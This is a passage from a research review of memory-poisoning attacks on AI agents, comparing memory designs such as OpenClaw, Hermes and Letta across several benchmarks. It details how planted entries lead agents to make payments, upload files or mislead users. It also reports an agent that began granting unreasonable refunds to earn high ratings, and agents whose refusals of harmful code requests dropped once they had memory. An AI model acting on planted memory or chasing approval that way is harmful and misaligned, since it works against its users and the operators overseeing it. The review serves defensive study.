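To test the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues put 400 of the false entries into memory alongside harmless ones, whether or not a given model had stored them itself. If they had used only the entries each model stored, they would have had about 15 action entries to test for Sonnet. Each trial then began in a new session without the document. They tested behaviour entries in a conversation of three to six turns and action entries in a task in a simulated OpenClaw environment.

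Half of the later requests were related to the planted entry and half were not. For instance, an entry about a favourite drinks brand is related to a question about shopping but not to one about tax. A separate model chose which memories to load for each request. The table shows the range across the six models.

| Planted entry and later request | Recalled | Acted on, once recalled |
|---|---|---|
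| Behaviour, related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Behaviour, unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Action, related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Action, unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

The 60–89% in the table is the share of recalled action entries that agents acted on, as stated in the paper's abstract. In the introduction, the researchers give the same range for recall, but their results show recall of 94–98%.

Pulipaka and colleagues think related entries work so well because they look like useful background. A model that reads about a user's supposed preference can follow it and still appear to be answering the question, while an unrelated entry is easier to ignore.

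They also calculated end-to-end rates, counting failed storage attempts in the denominator. This calculation excludes DeepSeek, which had the highest rate of acting on recalled behaviour entries, so including it might have raised the top of the range.

| Model | Behaviour, related | Behaviour, unrelated | Actions, related | Actions, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0% | 1.0% | 63.0% | 3.0% |
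| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0% | 1.0% | 66.0% | 3.0% |

Storage rates alone would rank these models in the wrong order. On related requests, GPT-5.4 stored 94% of the behaviour entries and Sonnet stored 72%, but GPT-5.4 had the lower end-to-end rate because it acted on fewer of the entries it recalled.

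Sonnet did far better than the other models on action entries, entirely because it stored so few of them. It stored 3 of 100 and later acted on all three. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but in the larger test Sonnet acted on 60% of the related action entries it recalled. An attacker who could add an entry to Sonnet's memory without going through the model, as the installation script did in the MemoryTrap case, would bypass its main protection.

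The 5% ceiling on unrelated requests applies only when a model selects memories by relevance. When the agent loaded its entire memory into every session, as OpenClaw does with its core files, up to 11% of unrelated requests went wrong. With a search that always returned the most similar entries, however weak the match, the estimate reached 27.5%. These figures show that unrelated requests are safe only for some agents, but they don't settle how the attack would fare on other memory designs.

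The end-to-end figures also seem to be for models that write their own memory, since the storage rates used are close to those for that setup. If a separate manager wrote the memory and the rates at later stages stayed the same, Sonnet's 52% for behaviour entries would fall to roughly 10% (0.136 × 0.875 × 0.825). This is only a rough guide, because Zang and colleagues' results suggest that the later rates might change too.

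Some of the simulated jobs resemble those of public agents. With a planted entry in memory, agents doing customer support for businesses acted on it in 23 of 54 sessions, although about half the requests across the whole test were unrelated to the entry. Agents managing social media accounts did so in 5 of 54 sessions, and agents administering servers in 27 of 30. The researchers suggest that the attack works best where the job already consists of running commands, handling files or sending messages. The low figure for social media is mildly encouraging, but it comes from only nine scenarios, each run with six models.

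The conversational tests also covered entries promoting a product or brand, the kind that Microsoft found businesses trying to plant. These entries influenced 41.5% of the conversations on average, slightly more than any other kind, and half of those conversations were on unrelated subjects. Entries that invented a personal attribute influenced 40.0%. Models often treated an invented health condition or money problem as a real limit on what they could recommend.

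Each related or unrelated figure for a single model comes from about 100 trials, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little. A language model also judged whether the agent had acted on the entry. However, another research group found the same general result in a July 2026 study that planted entries through a single e-mail. The whole attack worked in 71.4% of runs on one kind of agent and 87.5% on another, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026).

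### An ordinary user of a shared agent

Each of those assistants serves one person, and an attacker has to reach it through a document or an e-mail. An attacker can reach a public agent with a shared memory store just by using the agent. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with an attack called MINJA, and its results are among the closest from 2025 to the case of a public agent.

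After each task, the agents in this study store the user's query and their own reasoning in an experience memory. When a new query arrives, they recall the three to five most similar records as worked examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send queries and read the replies, but can't edit the memory directly or change what other users type. The attacker wants the agent to confuse two things, so that when another user asks about one patient, for instance, it looks up a different one.

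Dong and colleagues tested this attack on a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and an agent that answers exam questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each pair of items they wanted an agent to confuse, they sent 10 or 15 hostile queries, shuffled among 30 to 50 harmless queries from other users. On average, 98.2% of the hostile queries produced the record the attacker wanted. The agents then followed the attacker's reasoning on 76.8% of other users' queries about the targeted item.

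The 76.8% already covers all three stages, because it is the share of later queries that went wrong after the attacker had finished, including cases where some plantings had failed. Using the product rule to multiply it by 98.2% would count storage twice. The 76.8% is also the effect of a batch of planted records, and a single record would presumably have a smaller effect.

Success rates varied widely by task. The attack succeeded on 57.0% of queries when it aimed to make the agent mix up patients in one hospital dataset, and on 98.9% when it aimed to make the agent mix up products in the shopping test on GPT-4o. Answers to unrelated queries barely got worse in the medical and shopping tests, so an operator who watched only general performance would have had little warning.

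The shopping agent's write policy was to store only tasks that the user had judged successful. This filters out honest mistakes, but an attacker can approve their own hostile task. Many public agents ask users for a rating or a thumbs-up, and would have the same weakness if they used that feedback to decide what to remember.

MINJA's test agents didn't run on a public platform. A Princeton team came closer to that setting by targeting ElizaOS, a framework for agents that operate on platforms such as Discord and X. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas introduces the team's paper with the example of an assistant that goes on a spending spree because it misremembered something someone had said on Discord. MINJA is more useful for estimating risk across tasks because it provides repeated measurements on three different agents.

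### How much genuine memories help

An agent recalls only a few of its stored records, so a planted record has to compete with genuine ones. If the store is nearly empty, it has little competition. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argued that MINJA's results depended on this kind of idealised condition. This is the health-records paper that TechRadar mentioned.

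They repeated the attack on a health-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with a memory holding six genuine records. Four were general medical queries, and two concerned the same patient as the attack.

| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six genuine records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% |

The two models seem to have resisted the attack at different stages. The paper's "injection success rate" fell from 100% to about 27% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers say this is because the agent was less likely to select the hostile records for a later query, so the rate partly measures recall. For Llama the rate stayed near 100%, which suggests that the agent still recalled the hostile records but followed the genuine examples instead.

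The drop is large, but it comes from a small test. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients, one question about the length of a hospital stay, and 50 variants of the attack. Their attacker sent only two hostile queries in this comparison, compared with 15 in the original medical experiments, though sending four made no significant difference. Their agent also matched records by counting the character edits that separate two pieces of text, so a genuine record with similar wording and the same patient number would score well.

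In the original experiments, the store also held harmless records. The medical agent started with four, and other users' queries were mixed in with the attacker's. The most important difference may be that none of those queries concerned the targeted item, whereas the new study made the planted records compete directly with others on the same subject.

Dong and colleagues had seen something similar when they varied the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 and measured attack success again.

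| Agent and data | 25 harmless queries | 100 harmless queries |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, MIMIC-III dataset | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Medical records, eICU dataset | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The researchers attribute the first row's result to short queries that look alike across patients, which lets harmless records crowd out the planted ones. In the other two tests, four times as much harmless traffic barely helped.

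Together, the two studies suggest that the number of genuine entries matters less than how well they match the question. A shop's agent that has answered 500 questions about refunds would probably be hard to mislead about refunds, but it might be easy to mislead about a product that went on sale yesterday, because it has no genuine entries about that product to recall. Deleting old entries removes any hostile ones among them, but it could also make the agent easier to mislead by removing genuine entries that compete with hostile ones.

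Genuine entries seem to help less in preventing false ones from being stored. Pulipaka and colleagues ran half their attempts with harmless memories already present, and the storage rate hardly changed for most models. Genuine entries therefore seem to protect an agent mainly by making it less likely to recall or follow a false one.

### Social media comments that contain no instruction

Most of these attacks give the agent some kind of instruction, but a public feed can also influence an agent with plain opinions if the agent stores them. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, released in August 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference) tested this with OpenClaw agents that summarise social media for their owners.

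The attacker posts comments that express an opinion on some topic but contain no instructions to the agent. The agent reads the comments while preparing its daily summary and stores some of them. When the owner later asks about the topic, a separate language model judges whether the agent's answer is supportive, opposed or neutral. The attack succeeds if the answer leans the way the attacker wanted.

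The attack works only if the user first installs a third-party summarising tool supplied by the attacker. This tool contains the rule for which comments the agent keeps, so the attacker controls the agent's write policy as well as some of the posts it reads.

With the tool installed, the attack worked at least 96% of the time on six lightweight models. On GPT-5.5 it reached 91% in two of the four kinds of task, with some shift in the other two. The experiments ran in a simulated network, using 7,000 comments modelled on Reddit discussions.

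Because the attacker's tool selects the comments, these rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would store a stranger's opinion. They are better evidence of what happens after an opinion is stored. OpenClaw includes its memory file in the model's standing instructions, so recall is nearly automatic, and the models mostly repeated the stored opinion when answering the agent's owner.

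Seo and colleagues suggest that biased comments could also enter memory naturally if they dominated the discussion of a topic in a feed. That seems plausible for an agent whose write policy is to save whatever people are talking about. The 96% figure does not show how often this happens, which would take an experiment with an accurate summarising tool.

### Why a test in one session misses the effect

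In all of these experiments, the planted entry had no effect until after the first session, so the researchers would have missed the effect if they had stopped there.

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied the delay itself. In an article reprinted by Stuff, the colleague says they examined 2,614 simulated trajectories, each following an agent with memory through a series of steps under attack. They used four kinds of attack, which they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. They tracked the agent's behaviour throughout instead of recording only whether the attack eventually worked.

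Some of the attacked agents were hard to tell from normal ones for much of the interaction. Tests that checked each step separately could miss slow-drift and backdoor-trigger attacks in particular, because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

In some trajectories, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack took effect. An operator who sees an odd reply, tests the agent the next day and finds nothing wrong may therefore wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away.

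The article gives no success rates, so developers can't use the study to estimate how common delayed effects are. The study is still a reason for them to run tests for longer than one exchange.

A longer test also has to include requests that are likely to reveal the planted entry. If a stored entry has an independent 5% chance of affecting each unrelated request, ten such requests have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of exposing it. Researchers who planted the entry know what to ask about, but an operator searching for an unknown entry doesn't, and would probably learn more by reading the store.

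Newer tests include a delay between planting a memory and measuring its effect. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, takes agents through ordinary banking, travel, office and messaging tasks in runs of 3 to 60 sessions that share one memory. In 31 of the runs, the agent first replays a recorded history that averages 48 sessions and about 500 messages. A planted entry then sits among many records of genuine activity, which is much closer to the situation of a public agent that has been working for months. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) uses a related method without an attacker, giving agents the same requests after different amounts of history.

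## The same attack on different memory designs

Most of the experiments so far varied the attack or the model but kept the memory design fixed. To find out whether retention settings matter, researchers have to run the same attack on agents that store and read memory differently. Two benchmarks published in 2026 do this, and both show large differences between designs.

### OpenClaw and Hermes

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and each kept its default prompts and memory settings, so the differences between them don't come from the model.

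In each case, the agent does an ordinary task that involves text from an attacker, such as an email or a web page. A language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains what the attacker wanted stored, word for word or paraphrased. In a new session, a user asks something related, and the researchers check whether the agent's answer or actions reflect the planted entry.

On average, OpenClaw stored the entry in 34.25% of cases and Hermes in 66.67%. OpenClaw then acted on 17.40% of the entries it had stored, and Hermes on 64.70%. The averages cover slightly different attacks because one attack relies on the agent turning completed tasks into procedures, which only Hermes does. Without that attack, Hermes's averages are 68.3% for storing the entry and 65.3% for acting on it once stored.

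Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on | OpenClaw: overall | Hermes: stored | Hermes: acted on | Hermes: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Delayed instruction to remember | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
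| Claim stored through compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past task | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Procedure from a tampered task | – | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

Across the five attacks that both agents faced, the average overall rate was 5.3% for OpenClaw and 44.0% for Hermes.

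The gap is widest for plausible false facts, which are also the attack that looks most like an ordinary public post. However, the 0.5% for OpenClaw is a rough estimate. The agent stored about 50 of 600 planted facts and acted on about three of those, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%.

All these rates come from one model. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers put the attacker's text in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. An agent that fetches a post with its own tools may get no such warning, so the rates could be higher in practice.

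### Why Hermes was easier to attack

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent writes, how soon compaction starts and how memory reaches a new session.

Hermes has the more permissive write policy. According to its documentation, Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, Hermes saves preferences, corrections, facts about its environment and completed work without being asked. The policy seems to matter most for plausible false facts, which Hermes stored almost eight times as often as OpenClaw.

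The explanation based on compaction is less certain. Dash and colleagues describe a compaction threshold of 2,200 characters in Hermes, which hostile text can easily reach. Nous Research's documentation gives 2,200 characters as the maximum size of the agent's notes file, or about 8 to 15 entries. When the file is full, the agent gets an error and must shorten or remove entries before it can add another. The documentation may describe a later version than the one tested. If it also applies to the tested version, the relevant setting is the notes file's size limit, which makes the agent rewrite its notes often.

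The agents also differ in how they read memory. Hermes copies its memory files into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the model receives every entry whatever the user asks. Dash and colleagues report that OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model starts a search.

OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says the current version loads its long-term memory file at the start of each session but finds most of its dated daily notes only by searching. Before compaction, it saves important context to a daily note. If the tested version did the same, most planted entries may have ended up in the daily notes, where the model had to look for them. That would also explain why recall was nearly automatic in Seo and colleagues' experiment with social media comments, which used the same agent but relied on the long-term memory file.

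The table roughly shows how much writing and reading each contribute. For plausible false facts, an agent that wrote like OpenClaw and read like Hermes would have an overall rate of 0.0833 × 0.4212 = 3.5%, and the reverse combination would have a rate of 0.645 × 0.0593 = 3.8%. Either change alone would remove most of Hermes's 27%. For delayed instructions, the two agents' storage rates are close and nearly all of the difference arises after storage, so a stricter write policy like OpenClaw's would help little.

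These estimates assume that how an agent stores an entry doesn't affect whether the agent later acts on it. That assumption may not hold, because Zang and colleagues found that rewording during storage reduced recall.

### Always-loaded and searched memory

Pulipaka and colleagues more directly tested ways of reading memory by changing how the agent selected what to read. The table shows how often the agent recalled entries about its conversational behaviour. The two searches drew on a pool of 40 to 60 entries.

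| How the agent reads memory | Recalled for a related request | Recalled for an unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Loads everything | 100% | 100% |
| Searches and takes the 15 most similar entries | 97–99% | 34–44% |
| Searches and takes the 5 most similar entries | 90–92% | 3–6% |
| A separate model selects entries | 90–95% | 3–8% |

The first row is true by design. The method makes little difference for related requests, because a search for memories about refunds will usually find a planted entry about refunds. Searching mainly protects unrelated conversations, and how well it does so depends on the kind of entry. For entries about actions, such as where to upload files, both searches recalled the planted entry for 98–99% of unrelated requests, while the separate model recalled it for 13–19%.

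These results seem to conflict with MPBench, where OpenClaw acted on few of the entries it had stored, even though the later requests were also related to the planted entry. A likely explanation is that Pulipaka and colleagues' search ran automatically for every request, whereas OpenClaw's model had to choose to search. An agent that doesn't search can't recall any entry, hostile or useful, so some of OpenClaw's apparent safety may come from using its memory less. MPBench didn't measure whether the agents remembered harmless things equally well, so its results can't confirm this.

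### How public exposure changes a small rate

A 0.5% success rate may be acceptable for a private assistant that rarely meets hostile text. A public agent can face the same attack many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the rates for plausible false facts. The first three rows cover the range of uncertainty for OpenClaw, and the last row is for Hermes.

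| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1.5% | 14.0% | 77.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 27% | 95.7% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The attack's lower success rate against OpenClaw still helps defenders. An attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to succeed against OpenClaw, compared with about four against Hermes. Two hundred attempts take longer and are easier to notice, so an operator who limits how often each account can write has a real chance of stopping the attack.

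Independence means that knowing the outcome of one attempt doesn't help predict the next, and that p stays the same throughout. Neither is quite true. If the agent rejects a message, it will probably reject an identical copy too, so a thousand copies have a much lower chance of success than a thousand independent attempts. An attacker who varies the message comes closer to independence, and one who learns from the agent's public replies can do better than the formula predicts.

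The formula may also understate the risk from each planted entry, because MPBench used only one later question per case. Many people may ask a public agent about the same subject. Suppose an agent has an 8.33% chance of storing a false fact, and each of 20 later users then has an independent 5.93% chance of triggering it. The chance that the attempt misleads at least one user is 0.0833 × (1 − 0.9407²⁰), or about 5.9%, which is about twelve times the single-question rate.

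### Five memory systems under one attack

MPBench compares two complete agents. *MemoryDojo* keeps the tasks and tools the same and varies the memory system. It tests five open-source memory systems on 155 task sequences.

The attacker's text appears once, usually in the first session, attached to the result of a tool call. The agent then does ordinary tasks in new sessions. The main measure is the share of these later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending a particular payment.

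The researchers then had a second model optimise the attack text for each memory system. It repeatedly proposed changes and tested them on separate practice tasks. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 sequences in which all tasks were of one type, such as banking or travel.

| Memory system | What it stores and recalls | Later tasks affected, original text | Later tasks affected, optimised text |
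|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on whole sessions, linked to related notes | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | Whole sessions, but recalls only extracted relations between things | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | A core section that it always loads, plus two searchable stores | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Facts that a model extracts from each session | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the sessions they came from | 20.4% | 29.8% |

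Differences in storage explain little of this. All the systems except Mem0 stored at least part of the planted text in more than 95% of runs, with either version of the attack. Mem0 did so in 61% of runs before the attack was optimised and 77% after, probably because extracting facts discards some of the text.

Recall differed much more. With the optimised text, A-MEM and Memora recalled planted content in about 93% of later tasks, and Graphiti did so in 31%. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it. Hostile text can therefore remain in a store without affecting the agent, at least until somebody changes how the agent reads the store.

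Optimising the planted text also changed which systems looked safest. Letta had been less affected than A-MEM and Memora but became the most affected of the five. It recalled the planted content only slightly more often than before, but the agent acted on 64% of those recalls, up from 24%.

The model also had a large effect. With the same optimised text, the share of Letta's later tasks affected ranged from 4.9% on GPT-5.4-mini to 46.3% on GPT-5.6-Luna. Graphiti had the lowest rate on all four models tested. The text was optimised against Luna, so an attack designed for the other models might affect them more.

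Letta's results also suggest that an attack on always-loaded memory tends to affect either nearly every task in a run or none. With the original text, the attack affected only 16.7% of Letta runs, against 45.7% of A-MEM runs, although the shares of affected tasks were much closer. On A-MEM, the attack affected more runs but fewer tasks in each affected run.

### Persistence and spread

The planted content can reach a later session in two ways. The agent may recall the original entry, or it may recall a newer entry that also contains the attacker's content. MemoryDojo calls the first persistence and the second propagation. Propagation can happen when the agent recalls a hostile entry, acts on it, and then stores an account of what it did. For example, an agent that recalls a false claim about where to send refunds may send refunds there and then store a record of having done so.

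The next table covers only the later tasks in which the agent recalled hostile content, using the optimised text.

| Memory system | Original entry only | Newer entries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Graphiti | 63% | 18% | 20% |
| Letta | 46% | 1% | 53% |
| Mem0 | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Memora | 48% | 12% | 40% |

Newer entries were involved in 37% to 63% of these cases, compared with 18% to 40% with the original text, so the more effective attack also spread more. The researchers suggest that several entries with the same message reinforce one another and make the message look like an established requirement.

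Cleaning up is harder once a planted entry has spread to other records. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) deleted a planted entry, or set of entries, from the store and repeated the question, which corrected more than 90% of the wrong answers. But they knew exactly which entries to delete. An operator who finds the original entry weeks later also has to find the records the agent has written since, and some of those may look like ordinary accounts of completed work.

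MemoryDojo may understate the problem for agents that save or summarise their whole context. Those agents can copy recalled memories back into the store, but MemoryDojo prevents direct copying by leaving recalled memories out of the session record it passes to the store.

### Time and competing memories

In another set of runs, MemoryDojo mixed the four types of task. Planted content still mainly affected the type of task it was written for. On A-MEM, for example, it affected 22.3% of later tasks of that type and 3.5% of later tasks of other types.

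In these mixed runs, the share of affected tasks on four of the systems was lower more than 30 sessions after the planting than in the first ten. On Letta, it stayed at about 15% throughout, and the agent still recalled the planted content in more than half of later tasks. This is probably because Letta always loads its core section, so an entry there doesn't have to compete in a search.

Letta was again the exception when the store was already full of harmless material, but in the opposite direction. The table compares the mixed runs that started with an empty store to those that first replayed a recorded history.

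| Memory system | Later tasks affected, empty store | Later tasks affected, after about 50 harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The systems stored the planted text about as often as before but recalled it much less. On Letta, recall fell from 56% of later tasks to 8%, and the attack had no effect in any of 124 runs. The researchers think existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core section, so the planted text rarely got in. If so, an always-loaded section is most dangerous while it is nearly empty. A developer could fill it with trusted material before opening the agent to the public, although the researchers did not test this.

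The other systems remained vulnerable. Agents using Memora did what the attacker wanted in 5.3% of tasks, but this happened at least once in 45% of runs.

Gao and colleagues found a similar decline with a larger store. When they increased the number of unrelated records from 50 to 500, the share of answers that followed the attacker fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, to 39–44%. Without an attack, the share of correct answers also fell, by 1 to 8 points. Extra records therefore hide useful entries too, though less than hostile ones.

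### What the comparisons cannot isolate

MPBench and MemoryDojo both show that design matters, but neither can show how much any one setting contributes. Hermes and OpenClaw differ not only in how they read memory but also in their write policies, file sizes, prompts and tools. Dash and colleagues offer plausible explanations, but they did not test them by changing one of these features and running the attack again.

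MemoryDojo controls more of the experimental setup, but each memory system still writes and searches memories in its own way and has its own recall limit. Mem0 returned up to 20 results, while A-MEM returned 5 notes, including linked ones. The ranking might have been different with equal limits. *MemHarmBench* (2026) has the same problem because it runs identical cases on OpenClaw and Claude Code, but both keep their native memory.

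A few experiments vary a single feature. Gao and colleagues changed only the number of entries recalled for each request. Recalling more entries made attacks more successful, especially those that split a false claim across several harmless-looking entries, but recalling more than one barely improved performance on ordinary tasks. Gao and colleagues also compared two search methods on Mem0, one that matched entries by meaning and one that also matched keywords. Searching by meaning alone was safer and more accurate in all six comparisons. With GPT-5 and 500 stored records, a single false entry misled the agent in 12% of cases with search by meaning alone and 33% with the combined search.

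*MemForm* (2026) shows why a result for one memory design may not carry over to another. One of its attacks depends on the order in which an agent merges new experiences into its existing conclusions. That order made no difference on a system that stored separate episodes and searched them. Fabricated evidence, however, still changed the agent's behaviour there on 110 of 219 requests. Removing a processing step from memory can therefore block attacks that rely on that step without stopping others.

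### An experiment that would separate the settings

The missing experiment would take one open-source agent and one model, and vary the three features that Dash and colleagues identified.

| Setting | Cautious version | Permissive version |
|---|---|---|
| Write policy | Store only listed kinds of information | Store whatever seems useful |
| Compaction | Start when the context is nearly full | Start early |
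| Reading | Search on request | Load everything into each session |

Every combination of the three settings gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the agent. Each would have the same prompts, apart from the settings under test, and would face the same attacks and then the same later questions. Researchers would record separately whether the agent stored the planted entries, recalled them and acted on them. MPBench combines the last two, so it can't show whether OpenClaw failed to recall the planted entries or recalled them and ignored them.

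The effect of loading everything would be the average success rate of the four versions that do so, minus the average of the four that search. The other two settings are balanced across these groups, so they wouldn't distort the comparison. The eight results would also show whether settings interact. For example, a strict write policy might matter a lot when the agent loads everything but hardly at all when it seldom searches.

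Low success rates would require a large experiment. Distinguishing a 0.5% success rate from 1% takes about 4,700 attempts on each side at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, or roughly 1,200 for each of the four versions on a side. MPBench has 600 cases for each of its main attacks, so researchers would need to add new cases or repeat existing ones, and repeating a case provides less information than adding a new one.

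For a public agent, the experiment should also have many users write to one memory store, and it should test both a store that starts empty and one that already holds months of ordinary traffic. Each version should also attempt the same harmless tasks, including some that depend on remembering earlier sessions. Otherwise, an agent that hardly used its memory would appear to have the best settings.

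## Experiments on behaviour change without an attacker

Memory drift is a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from its accumulated memory entries, without any attacker. The agent may repeat whatever earned approval before, rely on a summary that omits an important qualification, or treat its own past mistakes as examples to follow.

Drift is harder to measure than an attack because researchers have no planted entry to look for, and an agent's work may get riskier over time for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, an email agent processed 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, from January 2000 to August 2001. The running total of unsafe replies rose, but it also rose for a stateless agent, because the emails became more frequent and more sensitive as Enron approached collapse.

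To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory after different numbers of interactions and put the same questions to each copy. For a question x and a memory built from ℓ interactions, they set U(x, ℓ) = 1 if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in memory. The rate q(ℓ) is the average of U over all the questions.

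This rate rose with the length of the history. Failures also rose in a similar test of OpenClaw-style agents, where a failure meant exposing marked credentials that the researchers had placed in the agent's files. Shuffling the history made little difference, so the accumulated content seems to matter more than its order. But U includes only the questions on which memory did harm, not any on which it made an unsafe agent safe, so q could overstate the net effect.

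### Old answers as examples

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that recall similar past tasks and use them as worked examples. The more a new request resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, a pattern they call experience-following. It helps when the stored answer was right and does harm when it was wrong.

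The experiments tested four write policies on three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one classified attacks on a network. The table shows how often each succeeded.

| Write policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting examples and add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
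| Store every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store what passes a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On two of the three tasks, an agent that stored everything did clearly worse than one that learned nothing. To test whether wrong entries were the cause, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent recall the same examples but replaced its stored answers with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. For the two looser write policies, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened as the agent completed more tasks, which is consistent with earlier errors causing later ones.

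The strictest policy did best, but it relied on an answer key. A public agent rarely has one, so its operator would probably have to use a language model's approval instead. That method helped a lot with health records, but on the driving task it did worse than adding nothing to memory.

As with planted entries, deleting a bad entry may not end its influence. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop they call error reproduction, in which an agent relearns a deleted faulty rule from records of tasks where it followed that rule.

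Wang and colleagues compared agents that saved the guidance they wrote for each task with agents that discarded it after one use. Both kinds of agent kept records of the tasks. The table shows success on new tasks after ten rounds of learning.

| Model and task | Guidance saved | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, simulated household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
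| Qwen3-Coder-Next, simulated household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance gave better results in every row, though only slightly better in the third. The comparison doesn't prove that the loop is responsible, because an agent that only rereads a bad rule would also do worse. Wang and colleagues found that faulty rules tended to follow earlier faulty rules, but they present this as an association. Their experiments and those of Xiong and colleagues measured competence, and an agent can become less competent without becoming dangerous.

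### What earned approval before

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety directly. They ran three experiments on memory, using models current at the time.

The first experiment used a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on a standard set of software bugs and turned its experience into strategies. It then received requests to write harmful code, once without memory and once with the strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other 25% of replies with memory neither refused nor produced the harmful result.

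This is the most striking of the three results because the agent wrote those strategies itself and nobody had put anything harmful into them. But the control only compares memory with no memory, so it can't show whether the agent's own experience mattered or whether any long block of advice about finishing coding tasks would have had the same effect.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request for which the highly rated action was wrong. In one medical case, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing advice to someone who had been shot.

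Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst, but even the leading models put past ratings ahead of the user's or the business's interests in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe response, which is convincing evidence that the models could handle the cases safely and that the memories caused the failures. However, the cases were designed so that what earned approval conflicted with what was needed, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work.

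In the third experiment, the conflict arose on its own. A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

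Round 60 has no special significance, since the timing of the collapse depended on when that customer turned up. Each check used only ten test requests, so the measurement is coarse. But the result suggests that drift can be sudden, in which case an operator watching for a gradual decline may get no warning.

Shao and colleagues then tried telling the agents to treat memories as reference material and decide independently.

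| Measure | No memory | With memory | With memory and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent produced the harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe responses in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

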